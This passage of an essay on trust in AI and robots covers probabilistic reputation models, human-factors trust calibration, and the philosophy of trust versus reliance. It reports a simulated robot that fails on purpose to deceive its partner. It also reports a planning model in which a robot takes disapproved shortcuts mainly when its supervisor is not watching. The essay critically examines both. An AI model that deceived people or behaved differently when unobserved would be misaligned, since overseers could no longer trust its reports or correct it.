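ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out that the derivation assumes *p* never changes. Because people and programs do change, Jøsang and Ismail give older evidence less weight. Each time a new outcome arrives, the agent multiplies its existing counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 and then adds the new outcome, so it only has to store the two running totals.

With a forgetting factor of 0.8, the same record of eight successes and two failures gives different estimates depending on when the failures occurred. If they were the last two pallets, the faded counts are about 2.66 good and 1.80 bad, and the estimate is 0.57. If they were the first two, the counts are about 4.16 and 0.30, and the estimate is 0.80. Without forgetting, the estimate is 0.75 in both cases. Under the stakes used earlier, the robot should hand over a pallet only if its degree of trust is above 0.611,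 so with forgetting it should do so if the failures came first but not if they came last.

Forgetting also lets an agent react faster. After 25 successes in a row, it takes 26 consecutive failures to bring the ordinary estimate below 0.5, but only four with a factor of 0.8. However, forgetting also prevents the agent from ever becoming very sure of anyone. At 0.8, the faded counts never add up to more than five outcomes, so even a perfect record cannot raise the estimate above 6 ÷ 7, or about 0.86. The designer has to match the factor to how quickly trustees are likely to change, because a poor choice either keeps stale evidence or discards good evidence.

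### Reports from other agents

An agent with little experience of a trustee can use the trustee's reputation, which in these models is the collective opinion of other agents. The simplest method is to add up everyone's counts. If the robot has seen eight successes and two failures, and a second robot reports six and four, the pooled estimate is 15 ÷ 22, or 0.68.

Teacy and colleagues show when witnesses' reports are as good as seeing all twenty pallets oneself. The trustee must behave the same way towards everyone, and the witnesses must report truthfully and count the same things as successes. A colleague who works harder for one robot than for another breaks the first condition, even if every witness is truthful.

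Simply adding reports together also gives the most weight to whoever reports the largest numbers, so a liar can outweigh everyone else by inventing a long history. In an example from Teacy and colleagues, an honest record gives an estimate of 0.66. Adding a report of roughly 200 successes and 200 failures lowers it to 0.61, but adding a report of 5,000 of each instead lowers it to 0.51.

One way to handle false reports is to ignore those that are far from the average. This works if most witnesses are honest, but when a trustee is new, the only witnesses may be agents with a reason to lie. Jøsang and Ismail instead discount each report according to the witness's own reputation. This protects against unknown witnesses, whose reports get no weight, but it assumes that an agent who trades honestly also judges others well.

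TRAVOS, the model of Teacy and colleagues, judges witnesses by how their earlier reports turned out. It works in two steps:

1. The truster sorts reports into five bands, such as 0.8 to 1. When a witness makes a report in that band, the truster looks up what happened on earlier occasions when the same witness made a report in the same band. From those outcomes it builds a beta distribution. The witness's accuracy is the share of this distribution that lies inside the band.
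2. The truster pulls the report towards complete ignorance, and pulls it further the lower the accuracy is. It does this to both the estimate and its spread, then converts the result back into counts and adds them to its own.

Suppose a witness claims to have seen the colleague unload 900 pallets and fail with 100. The robot has seen eight successes and two failures itself, and adding the witness's counts to its own would raise its estimate from 0.75 to 0.90. But if the robot has never tested this witness, the accuracy is only 0.2, the width of the band. The thousand pallets then count as about one success and half a failure, and the estimate stays at 0.74. If nine out of ten earlier reports in that band had been followed by a success, the accuracy would be 0.68, and the claim would count as about twelve successes and three failures.

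Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market with 101 providers, whose chances of success ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The truster had no experience with the providers and relied on 20 witnesses. Some witnesses were accurate, some added random noise, and some lied to mislead the truster as much as possible, for example by reporting 0.1 for a provider they would have rated 0.9. The researchers compared TRAVOS with a version of the beta reputation system that ignores outlying reports, and with a truster that always guesses 0.5.

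| Witnesses | Result |
|---|---|
| Half accurate, half lying | Both systems beat the constant guess. The error of TRAVOS fell as it gained experience of the witnesses, while its rival's did not. |
| All lying | Both did worse than the constant guess, TRAVOS by less. |
| All noisy | The rival was slightly better until the truster had dealt with each witness about ten times. After that its advantage shrank. |

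Witnesses could also do harm when the truster had some experience of its own. When half the witnesses lied and the truster had dealt with each witness only ten times before, relying on both its own experience and the witnesses made it less accurate for a time than ignoring the witnesses. This effect disappeared with twenty earlier dealings.

The simulated liars lied consistently, which made their behavior easy to learn. A truster could even get useful information from such a liar by reversing its reports, though TRAVOS only discounts them. The tests did not include a witness that told the truth for months and then lied about one important provider. Such a witness would be much harder to catch.

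### Strangers and false names

The beta estimate for a complete stranger is 0.5, so a robot that requires an estimate of at least 0.611 before handing over a pallet would never give one to a new colleague.

The usual reply is that an agent seldom starts without any experience of others. In Marsh's model, an agent's initial trust in a newcomer is its basic trust, which reflects its experience of everyone else. The beta method can also use this experience. A robot whose colleagues usually unload about 80% of their pallets could replace the 1 and 2 in the formula with 4 and 5, so that its trust in each newcomer starts at 0.8.

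In an open market, however, a seller with a bad record can benefit from returning under a new name, because newcomers start with a generous estimate. A seller with two good sales and eight bad ones has an estimate of 0.25, and a new name raises it to 0.5 at once. Jøsang and Ismail assume that some form of authentication prevents this, which is reasonable in a warehouse but much less so on the open internet.

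Other trustees behave well until the stakes rise. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings through honest sales and by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before paying. A forgetting factor would not have helped, since the sellers' most recent sales were honest too.

Weighting each sale by its value helps somewhat. A seller with a hundred honest $10 sales has an unweighted estimate of 0.99. If a $1,000 sale counts as one outcome and a $10 sale as a hundredth of one, the estimate drops to 0.67. But an honest trader in cheap goods gets the same low score as a fraudster with the same sales record, because neither has shown how they behave when a large sum is at stake.

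### Designing for selfish trustees

In *Rational Trust Modeling*, Nojoumian (2017) argues that designers should assume trustees are selfish and know how the trust score works, and then check whether honesty is the trustees' best response to it.

Nojoumian gives an example of two sellers who can each offer a sound item for $3 or a defective one for $2. Buyers cannot tell the difference and choose the cheaper item, so both sellers do best by cheating. If buyers also see a trust score, a simple rule is to raise it by μ after an honest sale and lower it by μ after a dishonest one. Nojoumian assumes that a seller gains slightly more by cheating than he loses from the lower score, and calls the difference σ. A seller can then cheat until his score is ruined and come back under a new name.

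Nojoumian's second rule adds a bonus, ρℓ, where ℓ is how long the seller has been active in the market and ρ is a constant. A seller who returns under a new name loses the bonus and has to earn it again. If he recovers it in five equal steps, he forgoes all of it at first, then four fifths, three fifths, two fifths and one fifth, a total of three times the bonus. Each unit of trust is worth half a unit of income in the model, so he loses 1.5ρℓ in income. Honesty is the better choice as long as this loss is greater than σ.

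He suggests similar additions for other ways of exploiting a score:

| What the trustee does | What the score should also reflect |
|---|---|
| Returns under a new name | Time in the market |
| Runs several accounts at once | Total number of past transactions |
| Builds up high trust, then cheats | Higher expectations of highly trusted agents |
| Is honest in cheap deals and cheats in expensive ones | The value of each transaction |

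The condition for honesty does not hold for newcomers, who have no bonus to lose and so still profit from cheating. It may also fail for established sellers, because a fraud as large as the fake painting could be worth more than a long history. The bonus also softens the penalty for established sellers who stay and cheat. If μ is 0.05 and the bonus is 0.04, a dishonest sale lowers a newcomer's trust value by 0.05 but an established seller's by only 0.01. Expecting more of trusted agents would counteract this, but Nojoumian offers these additions as illustrations and does not test them together. He leaves groups of colluding agents, like the men who praised each other on eBay, to more complicated versions of the method.

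A score with such a bonus is no longer an estimate of probability, because two equally reliable sellers get different scores if one has traded for longer. A designer who wants both a good forecast and a deterrent may need a separate score for each.

### New tasks

Someone's record on one task may be of little use in predicting how they will do on another. Marsh trusts his brother in general but would not trust him to fly a plane. Teacy and colleagues therefore keep a separate record for each kind of obligation, so trust starts at 0.5 for every new kind. When the robot's colleague faces her first pallet of glassware, the robot can either ignore the ten pallets of boxes she has already handled or assume that handling glassware is much the same.

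Marsh's compromise is to average over similar situations, but somebody has to decide which situations are similar. If the categories are narrow, the robot has little evidence in each, and if they are broad, they mix the jobs a person does well with those she does badly. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* describes models based on past behaviour as well suited to structured or predictable settings, and weaker where context and intention matter. Such models are close to ideal for a warehouse where the same few jobs recur all day, but an assistant that has to find help with a different kind of errand every morning would seldom have a relevant record.

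## Trust as a human state that machines estimate

The cognitive and probabilistic views both describe how an agent such as the warehouse robot should trust others. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, focus mainly on people's trust in the machine. Suppose the colleague comes back from lunch and finds the robot halfway through a pallet of glassware. She can let it finish or take over. On this third view, a good machine estimates how much she trusts it and acts so that her trust is neither too low nor too high.

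### Calibrated trust

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives a widely used definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine.

Like Castelfranchi and Falcone, Lee and See tie trust to a goal and separate the attitude from the act. In Lee and See's account, the attitude is partly emotional, so two people with the same beliefs about a robot may trust it to different degrees.

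Too much trust can cause problems, and so can too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. If the robot stacks 90 of every 100 pallets of glassware without a breakage, a colleague who expects 99 trusts it too much, and one who expects 60 trusts it too little.

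Trust can be right on average and still be a poor guide. Suppose one robot succeeds 60% of the time and another 95%, and the colleague expects 75% from the first and 80% from the second. Her average is correct, but she hardly distinguishes between them, which Lee and See call poor resolution. They also want trust to be specific, so that she can trust the robot with boxes but not with glass, or in the morning but not later in the day when low sun blinds its camera.

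To form such trust, people need to know how well the machine has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. Studies that Lee and See review found that a machine's worst behaviour has the most influence on trust, and that a small unpredictable fault can damage trust more than a large constant one. An operator can learn to correct for a constant fault, such as a scale that always reads two kilos too high.

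Overtrust is harder to identify than the definition suggests, because a missed failure alone does not show that someone trusted the automation too much. In several experiments, people who monitored reliable automation while doing other tasks missed many of its failures, whereas people with nothing else to do caught almost all of them. Those with other tasks may have trusted the automation too much. They may also have divided their attention sensibly, an explanation Lee and See also mention, because failures were rare and constant checking would have taken attention away from the other tasks.

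### Judging machines as people judge each other

David Atkinson, of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, wanted machines to give people the kind of evidence they already use to decide whom to trust, such as signs of competence, predictability and openness. He explains why in *David J. Atkinson on autonomous systems*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An autonomous system can get into far more situations than its engineers can test, so the people who work with it must judge it while it is operating. They will do so with the faculties they evolved for judging one another.

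Atkinson and Clark (2013), in *Autonomous Agents and Human Interpersonal Trust*, call this meeting point the "human social interface". They built on Castelfranchi and Falcone's account of trust as a structure of beliefs, and planned to study which beliefs people need before they will rely on an agent and which signals produce those beliefs.

Atkinson was most interested in benevolence. A frightened disaster victim may refuse to cooperate with a rescuer unless they believe the rescuer means well, and nobody knew whether a robot could inspire that belief. People tend to credit someone with benevolence only if that person could have chosen not to help. They usually assume that machines have no such choice, but some studies suggest that people start to attribute choice to a machine when its behaviour is complex and somewhat unpredictable. Atkinson was also drafting requirements for designers,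 including that the system should disclose any disposition that could harm a person's interests.

These faculties are easy to mislead. When Atkinson and Clark interviewed people who worked on Robonaut, a robotic assistant for astronauts, the astronauts said that safety and predictability mattered most. But according to the developers, dressing the robot in a spacesuit finally turned the astronauts' distrust into trust. The suit made the robot look like a member of the team but did not improve its skills. Atkinson and Clark warn that the shortcuts people use to judge one another may fail with machines, which do not share human senses, experience or culture.

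Atkinson thinks that in many fields, people overtrust machines more often than they undertrust them. His example is a driver who set the cruise control in his motorhome and went into the back to make a sandwich. Versions of that story have long circulated as an urban legend, so better evidence has to come from experiments.

### Following a robot through smoke

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing it perform badly. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the procedure. The 42 volunteers, most of them college students, did not know the purpose of the study. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each volunteer to a conference room. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled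 twice, while for others it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down.

While the volunteer was in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit the volunteer had come in through.

Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 people followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit, although Georgia Tech quotes him as saying that all of them followed its instructions. The researchers had expected people to ignore a robot that had already failed them. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and some still obeyed when it directed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

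In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that made mistakes. The researchers suggest that under time pressure the volunteers saw the robot as an authority. But they observed only behavior, and someone may follow a robot without thinking well of it. A volunteer might have suspected a drill, or assumed that a university would not let its robot lead anyone into danger. Whatever they thought, the volunteers relied on the robot far more than its record justified. A machine that predicts people's trust from its own past performance would have wrongly predicted that they would ignore it.

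### Planning around a trust that nobody can see

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a robot that does predict trust in this way and uses the prediction to plan. The robot and a person clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. The team scores points as follows:

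| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

The robot can see which objects are left but not the person's trust, which the model represents as a level from 1 to 7. Chen and colleagues therefore treat trust as a hidden variable in a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard method for planning when part of the situation is unknown. The robot assigns a probability to each level of trust and works through four steps.

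1. *Predict the person's response.* The model assumes that the person expects the robot to succeed with probability *b*, which rises with trust. The points they expect from letting it continue are *x* = *b* × (points for success) + (1 − *b*) × (points for failure), and they let it continue with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ). For the glass, if *b* is 0.5, then *x* is −3 and the person lets the robot continue about 5% of the time. If *b* is 0.9, then *x* is 1.8 and the figure is 86%.
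2. *Learn from the actual response.* Suppose the robot considers those two values of *b* equally likely and reaches for the glass. If the person lets it continue, the probability that they are the more trusting type rises from 0.5 to 0.86 ÷ (0.86 + 0.05), or about 0.95. If they step in, it falls to about 0.13.
3. *Allow for the effect of the outcome.* The new level of trust is α × (old level) + β, plus some random variation. The values of α and β depend on what just happened, such as the robot succeeding with a bottle or dropping the can.
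4. *Choose the next object.* The robot compares whole sequences of actions, including how each would change the person's trust, and starts the one with the highest expected score.

A robot that never drops anything still loses points if the person steps in. If it reaches for the glass right away and *b* is 0.5, the attempt is worth only 0.05 × 3, or about 0.14 points. If moving the bottles first raises *b* to 0.9, the attempt is worth about 2.6 points.

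Chen and colleagues estimated the model from the choices and trust ratings of 222 people who watched videos of the robot online. Trust rose after the robot succeeded and fell after it failed, and it fell further when it had been high. The model explained people's choices slightly better than one that left trust out, but it also had more parameters to adjust.

They then compared the planning robot with one that ignored trust and went for the most valuable objects first. Both versions of the robot always succeeded. Online, 101 people worked with the planning robot and 100 with the other. The planning robot's partners stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In a laboratory test with a real robot and ten people in each group, the planning robot's partners never stepped in for the can and stepped in 71% less often for the glass. The planning robot's teams scored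 significantly higher in both tests.

These results show that the order of the objects matters, but they are weaker evidence that a robot needs to estimate trust. Changes in average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. The experiment also did not include a robot with a fixed rule to start with the safest objects, which would have moved the bottles first without estimating trust. Estimating trust should be more useful when people start from very different levels, because the robot could then move the glass first for those who already trust it.

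### Earning the freedom to take a shortcut

Over many jobs, a robot may also have to choose between doing what people expect and doing what works best. Suppose the warehouse robot knows that an aisle is clear, but its supervisor believes it is blocked. Going through the aisle is faster than going around, but the supervisor may stop the robot if they see it heading there.

Zahedi and Sreedharan (2023), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, model this choice with four levels of trust. The supervisor watches the robot more often when trust is lower. The expected plan always raises trust by one level, up to the maximum. The most efficient plan also raises it if nobody is watching, since the supervisor sees only that the job got done. If the supervisor is watching, trust may fall. In one demonstration, the supervisor watches 74% of the time at the second-lowest level of trust and 24% at the highest, so the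 most efficient plan is worth the risk only after trust has grown. Under most of the settings they tried, the best policy was to follow the expected plan at the two lower levels and the most efficient plan at the two higher ones.

They tested this policy on 79 students, most of them graduates, who supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, a student could either watch the robot or earn extra points by labelling images. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust in the last round averaged 0.74 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with one that chose between the two plans at random, and 0.39 with one that always took the lowest-cost plan. Trust rose fastest with a robot that always did what people expected, but the total cost of its plans and the time spent watching it was much higher.

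### When to ask for help

A robot can also avoid being interrupted by asking its supervisor to do the task. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) studies a simulated robot that collects objects from grocery shelves. The robot succeeded with 97% of easy objects and 75% of hard ones. The robot and its supervisor, scored as a team, gained 3 points when the robot succeeded alone and lost 4 when it failed. They gained 1 point when the robot asked the supervisor to do the task and none when the supervisor interrupted.

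Mangalindan and colleagues estimated from the behaviour of 33 people that a supervisor lets the robot try a hard object 94% of the time when trust is high and 43% when it is low. An attempt that goes ahead is worth 1.25 points on average (0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4). Allowing for interruptions, an attempt is worth about 1.18 points when trust is high and 0.54 when it is low, while asking is always worth 1. The robot should therefore attempt a hard object only if the probability that trust is high exceeds about 0.73. The researchers' planner also considers later rounds but produced the same threshold, so their policy seems to depend almost entirely on the immediate risk of interruption.

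In a second experiment, 18 people worked with this robot and with one that never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the first and 69 with the second, and people reported more trust in the first. The researchers suggest that asking for help with a hard object can repair lost trust. They estimate that this turns low trust into high trust 13% of the time, but the margin of error is 17 percentage points, so the effect may not exist.

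The policy raises the score but does not necessarily calibrate anyone's trust. The robot fails with a quarter of hard objects no matter who supervises it, but it asks for help mainly from people who trust it little, so the people who trust it most get the fewest reminders that it can fail.

### Encouragement and trust

A robot's speech can affect trust as much as its actions. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) had people solve puzzles with a small robot that held spoken conversations without a human operator. One version only answered questions and gave basic guidance. The responsive version also offered help unasked and encouraged people who showed signs of frustration.

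On two trust scales from 0 to 100, the responsive robot scored 67 and 77, and the other robot 39 and 59. People who worked with the responsive robot got 66% of the task right, compared with 60% for those who worked with the other robot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People may therefore have trusted the responsive robot more simply because it was pleasant. They may also have had good reason to trust it more, since it gave helpful guidance in 84% of exchanges, compared with 68% for the other robot.

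The study, which Heron and Lau call a pilot, had too few participants to separate these explanations. They based these figures on 24 of 29 sessions, leaving out five in which speech recognition failed so often that conversation broke down. When they included all 29, the estimated advantage in trust fell to about 7 points on each scale, and the true advantage could be zero.

### Trust that the machine has not earned

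A machine that can raise people's trust can also raise it beyond what the machine deserves. Wearing a spacesuit does not make a robot better at its job, and a robot that says "we can figure this out" may be unable to. Atkinson and Clark recognise this danger in their own programme, and write that trust-inducing behaviour becomes "dangerous and deceptive puppetry" if a machine's signals do not reflect its real internal state. They want machines to give only honest signals, though they leave open how an engineer would measure something like a robot's diligence. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, and to show users how the machine has performed and in what conditions. They add that a simpler and less capable machine is sometimes the better choice, because people understand when to rely on it.

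Another reply is to reward the robot for the team's results rather than for being trusted. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that would drop the glass nine times in ten. The team loses 7.8 points on average if the person lets it try, so the person ought to step in. The robot first reached for the can to test the person's trust. If the person did not step in, it inferred that they trusted it too much, and deliberately failed with the bottles so that they would take over when it reached for the glass. This robot scored better on average than one that tried to maximise trust (−1.36 against −1.65).

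This robot corrects overtrust by deceiving its partner, but Chen and colleagues have not tested this on people. Their model assumes that people judge the robot by its apparent ability and do not expect it to deceive them. Someone who discovered that it had dropped the bottles on purpose would no longer fit the model, and might reasonably stop learning from its failures. Chen and colleagues chose this method partly because their robot arm could not speak, but a robot with a screen could display how often it drops glasses.

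In *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) formally define the robot's goal as appropriate trust, which means that the probability a person assigns to the robot meeting a given standard equals the real probability that it will. Suppose the colleague thinks there is an even chance that the robot has a new gripper. She expects it to handle glassware safely 90% of the time with the gripper and 30% without it, so her overall estimate is 60%. If her two figures are right, she trusts the robot too little if it has the gripper and too much if it doesn't. Telling her whether it has the gripper corrects her trust in either case.

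To meet this standard on its own, a robot needs an accurate estimate of its own reliability. Zahedi and Sreedharan assume in their planning model that the robot understands its task correctly, which is why they see no harm in a supervisor who stops watching. They acknowledge that this assumption may be false, and suggest giving the robot some doubt about its own model and a heavy penalty for failing unobserved, so that it does not seek complete trust. But a designer would have to choose the right amount of doubt. If the warehouse robot estimates that it handles glassware safely 95% of the time when the true figure is 70%, it will try to raise its colleague's trust to 95%, causing her to overtrust it when it is trying to calibrate her trust. To detect this error, someone else has to record how often the robot breaks glassware.

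## The case that machines can only be relied on

The cognitive, probabilistic and human-factors views differ on what trust is, but under all three the warehouse robot's colleague can trust it. Many philosophers think she can only rely on the robot to stack glassware, much as she relies on a shelf to hold it, because trust is an attitude towards people, who can betray it.

### Betrayal and disappointment

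Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), pointed out that people can go on relying on someone they no longer trust. If someone has poisoned food in the local shop, customers may have no choice but to keep buying there. They can rely on new security guards to deter poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's wish to protect his profits. But they trust him only if they also count on him to want them unharmed. For Baier, trust is reliance on another's goodwill, and it means accepting "vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

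The difference between trust and reliance shows when something goes wrong. The philosopher Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they had relied on his habits, not his goodwill.

Karen Jones made feeling central to the account of trust. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) quotes her definition of trust as an affective attitude of confidence in another's goodwill and competence, together with an expectation that the thought of being counted on will move the other to act. This attitude affects how the truster interprets events. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who distrusts a friend concludes that she is late because she has no regard for their feelings. Someone who trusted her would not readily assume this.

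Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* cites Onora O'Neill's observation that a patient may trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting any goodwill. Katherine Hawley therefore replaced goodwill with commitment. On her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates this with a worker who reliably brings too much lunch because he misjudges how much he needs. A co-worker may come to depend on the leftovers, but has no complaint when there are none, since nobody promised them. *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions* (Donati, 2024) quotes another of Hawley's examples, in which the owner of a vase can demand an apology from a friend who carelessly breaks it while looking after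 it, but can only be disappointed if a shelf collapses under it.

### Ryan's argument

Ryan applies these ideas to AI and criticises the 2019 guidelines from the European Commission's expert group on AI, which called for both the technology and the organisations behind it to be trustworthy. He argues that trust can apply to the organisations but not to the technology.

Ryan sorts theories of trust into three kinds. All of them require the truster to have confidence in the trustee, believe it is competent and be vulnerable to what it does, and he agrees that AI can meet these conditions. Affective theories, such as Jones's, add that the trustee must act out of goodwill. Ryan argues that AI cannot do this, because it feels nothing and its decisions do not matter to it. Normative theories add that it must be appropriate to blame the trustee if it fails to do what it should. He argues that AI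 fails this condition too, because it cannot bear moral responsibility.

That leaves only "rational" theories, which treat trust as a prediction and the trustee's motive as irrelevant. AI satisfies these, but Ryan says they describe reliance, not trust. He cites Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They may find him reliable, but they never placed trust in him, so he could not betray it if he later mistreated them. Yet on a rational theory, they would count as trusting him.

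The example is a stronger objection to a theory that bases trust only on past behaviour than to Castelfranchi and Falcone's, in which the truster also forms beliefs about the trustee's will. An employee who knows why her employer behaves well can foresee that he will stop if the sanctions disappear. Her expectation is well informed, but Ryan would still deny that it is trust, because she expects no goodwill or moral commitment from him. The example therefore distinguishes a well-informed expectation of behaviour from an expectation of goodwill or moral commitment, but it doesn't settle which of them is trust.

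Ryan's 2020 argument covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, because he considered general AI speculative. Many language-model agents now handle a far wider range of tasks. His argument still applies to them if they lack feelings and moral responsibility, which greater skill alone would not give them.

### Trusting and being trusted are separate questions

Ryan asks whether a machine can be a proper object of trust. Whether a machine can itself trust is a separate question, and the premises apply to it differently.

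| What trust requires | The robot as trustee | The robot as truster |
|---|---|---|
| The trustee's goodwill towards the truster (Baier) | Excluded, if it cares about nothing | Doubtful, if nobody can bear goodwill towards a robot |
| A feeling of optimism in the truster (Jones) | No obstacle | Excluded, if it feels nothing |
| A commitment that the trustee can break (Hawley) | Excluded, if only a responsible agent can have one | No obstacle, if it can believe that a person has one |
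| A trustee who is open to blame (normative theories) | Excluded, on Ryan's view | No obstacle |

Hawley's account is the most favourable to a machine as truster. The robot needs no feelings to record that its colleague agreed to unload the pallet, and to treat this differently from the fact that she usually unloads pallets. If unloading is only her habit, she can leave this pallet without saying anything, but if she agreed to do it, the robot can expect her to say when she is called away, and can ask her for an explanation if she doesn't.

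A commitment, in Hawley's sense, is something a person can be at fault for breaking. A designer might count the intentions of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, or Cohen and Levesque's joint commitments, as a robot's commitments, but the robot can't be at fault for breaking them. If it drops a joint goal without telling its partner, it has malfunctioned, and its makers or operators have to answer for that.

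The robot's lack of feeling is a bigger obstacle to calling it a truster. In her Tanner Lectures, Baier describes trust as a combination of belief, feeling and will. The feeling is easiest to notice when it is missing, for instance after moving from a friendly neighbourhood to a tense one. When the colleague forgets a pallet, the robot lowers its estimate of her but feels no resentment. If trusting requires the capacity to feel betrayed, the robot has never trusted her. Castelfranchi and Falcone require only that the truster have a goal that can fail, which the robot has.

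### Trust in ropes and in the ground

Castelfranchi and Falcone treat trust in a forklift as a simple case of the attitude people have towards each other, and moral trust as a richer case. On their theory, Ryan's argument shows that machines cannot be trusted in one sense of the word. Using "trust" in the broader sense also lets us distinguish having a good opinion of the trustee from relying on it because there is no alternative, as when the robot's battery is flat.

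Other philosophers dispute the premise that only agents can be trusted. In *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, Tallant argues that people do trust objects, though the title indicates that they shouldn't. In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) describes a basic trust in people, objects and one's own senses that comes before any justified belief and does not depend on goodwill or commitment.

Nguyen's proposal is the most detailed. He defines trusting something to do a job as having "an attitude of not questioning" that it will do it. This attitude combines a disposition to accept immediately that the thing will work with a second disposition to turn aside doubts about the first. For example, a nervous beginner who hangs from a climbing rope while worrying about it relies on the rope without trusting it, whereas an experienced climber trusts the rope and thinks about the climb.

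Nguyen gives an example from his own life, in which another driver lost control and hit him head-on. Afterwards he judged the average driver's goodwill the same way and relied on other drivers just as much, but he could no longer put the danger out of his mind. Theories that base trust on goodwill have trouble explaining this loss of trust.

Nguyen also accepts Baier's test, and argues that objects can pass it. People who have lived through earthquakes write of being betrayed by the ground. Nguyen compares this feeling to being betrayed by one's own memory or shaking hands, and does not think the ground deserves moral blame. Trust lets something outside a person work as part of their own thought and action, so when that thing fails, it feels as if a part of themselves has failed.

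The account has odd results when applied to trust between people. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, points out that Kant's neighbours would count as trusting him once they stopped checking whether he was on time. He also cites cases in which one person seems to trust another while still monitoring them. Nguyen can accept some of this because he presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust, alongside forms that involve goodwill or commitment.

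Nguyen models this attitude partly on Bratman's theory of intentions, the origin of the BDI design, but does not ask whether machines can have it. A robot could treat its colleague's reliability as a BDI agent treats an intention. After a long good record, it would stop checking on her and start again only after something serious, such as a missed deadline. The robot with a fixed rule for heavy pallets is different because it cannot question the person who receives them, and so has no doubts to turn aside.

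### Durante's comparison

Durante compares the two positions for artificial agents as both trusters and trustees. The first holds that only reliance applies to them, because their value lies in being predictable and because trust requires a human relationship. He defends the second, which holds that trust can apply. He argues that there would be nothing left to trust a fully predictable agent with, but that agents that keep adapting to one another are never fully predictable. How predictable an agent seems also depends on the observer. Somebody reading a learning program's code sees it following rules, while a user who sees only its behavior sees it making choices.

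He then looks for substitutes for the human qualities that machines lack. In place of repentance, a third party can record an agent's failures and make them public. In place of fear of punishment, each failure can lower the agent's success rate until the system stops it from acting.

A public record of failures helps others predict a software agent, and automatic exclusion limits the damage it can do. Both measures would be useful in a market of such agents, but Baier could recommend them too, since neither turns a failure into a betrayal. Unpredictability is not enough for trust either, because a farmer can take a risk on the rain without trusting it. Durante is more persuasive when he argues that someone deciding whether to hand over a task usually needs information about the agent more than its repentance. He draws on Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, who argue that people should not trust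 agents whose way of making decisions is hidden from them, and that developers should restrict the use of self-modifying code. Someone who preferred the word "reliance" could adopt the same rules.

### Where the choice of word matters

Viehoff treats the dispute as a decision about which concept people should use. He argues that if everyone used the same concept, and knew that everyone did, it would not matter which one it was. Some would say that the colleague trusts the robot, and others that she relies on it and has stopped checking.

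In practice people do not share a concept of trust, and both the broad and the narrow concept carry risks. Viehoff reports that critics of the broad concept worry that talk of trustworthy AI works as advertising, which may make the public less sceptical and draw attention away from monitoring and regulation. His own concern is that the narrow concept makes it harder to *distrust* machines. On Hawley's account, distrust, like trust, requires that the other party has a commitment, but we distrust them when we don't expect them to keep it. If a robot cannot have commitments, a worker who says "don't trust that robot with glass" is strictly speaking confused. "Don't rely on it" is no substitute, because her colleagues may have to rely on it. Nguyen quotes a trail-running manual that warns runners not to trust wooden bridges. Runners may still have to cross them, so the advice is to slow down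 and pay attention.

Ryan's most serious concern is responsibility. Andreas Matthias argued that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Ryan answers that a company is responsible for the products it sells, even when they behave unexpectedly. He fears that calling a machine trustworthy would give its makers an excuse to avoid that responsibility. He says eBay users trust the company but only rely on its algorithms.

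But Ryan's conclusion about responsibility does not depend on his choosing the word "reliance" over "trust". Viehoff describes Philip Nickel's account, in which a doctor can trust a diagnostic system by giving it discretion and expecting it to serve its purpose. If it fails, the doctor blames its designers. Ryan and Nickel would both look for the people responsible for the agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking in Melbourne. Neither theory settles how to divide the blame between the user, the developers of the agent and those who left the booking system unprotected.

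Donati looks for a middle position. A driverless car may have to choose whom to endanger, so she thinks that treating it as something we merely rely on, like a shelf, leaves out something morally important. She concedes that a landmine also has grave consequences, but replies that it does not assess a situation before it acts. This difference is a good reason to specify how a car should weigh people's safety, and to test whether it does. Engineers could do both whether we call our attitude to the car trust or reliance, since the task it must do reliably should include protecting other people as well as its passengers.

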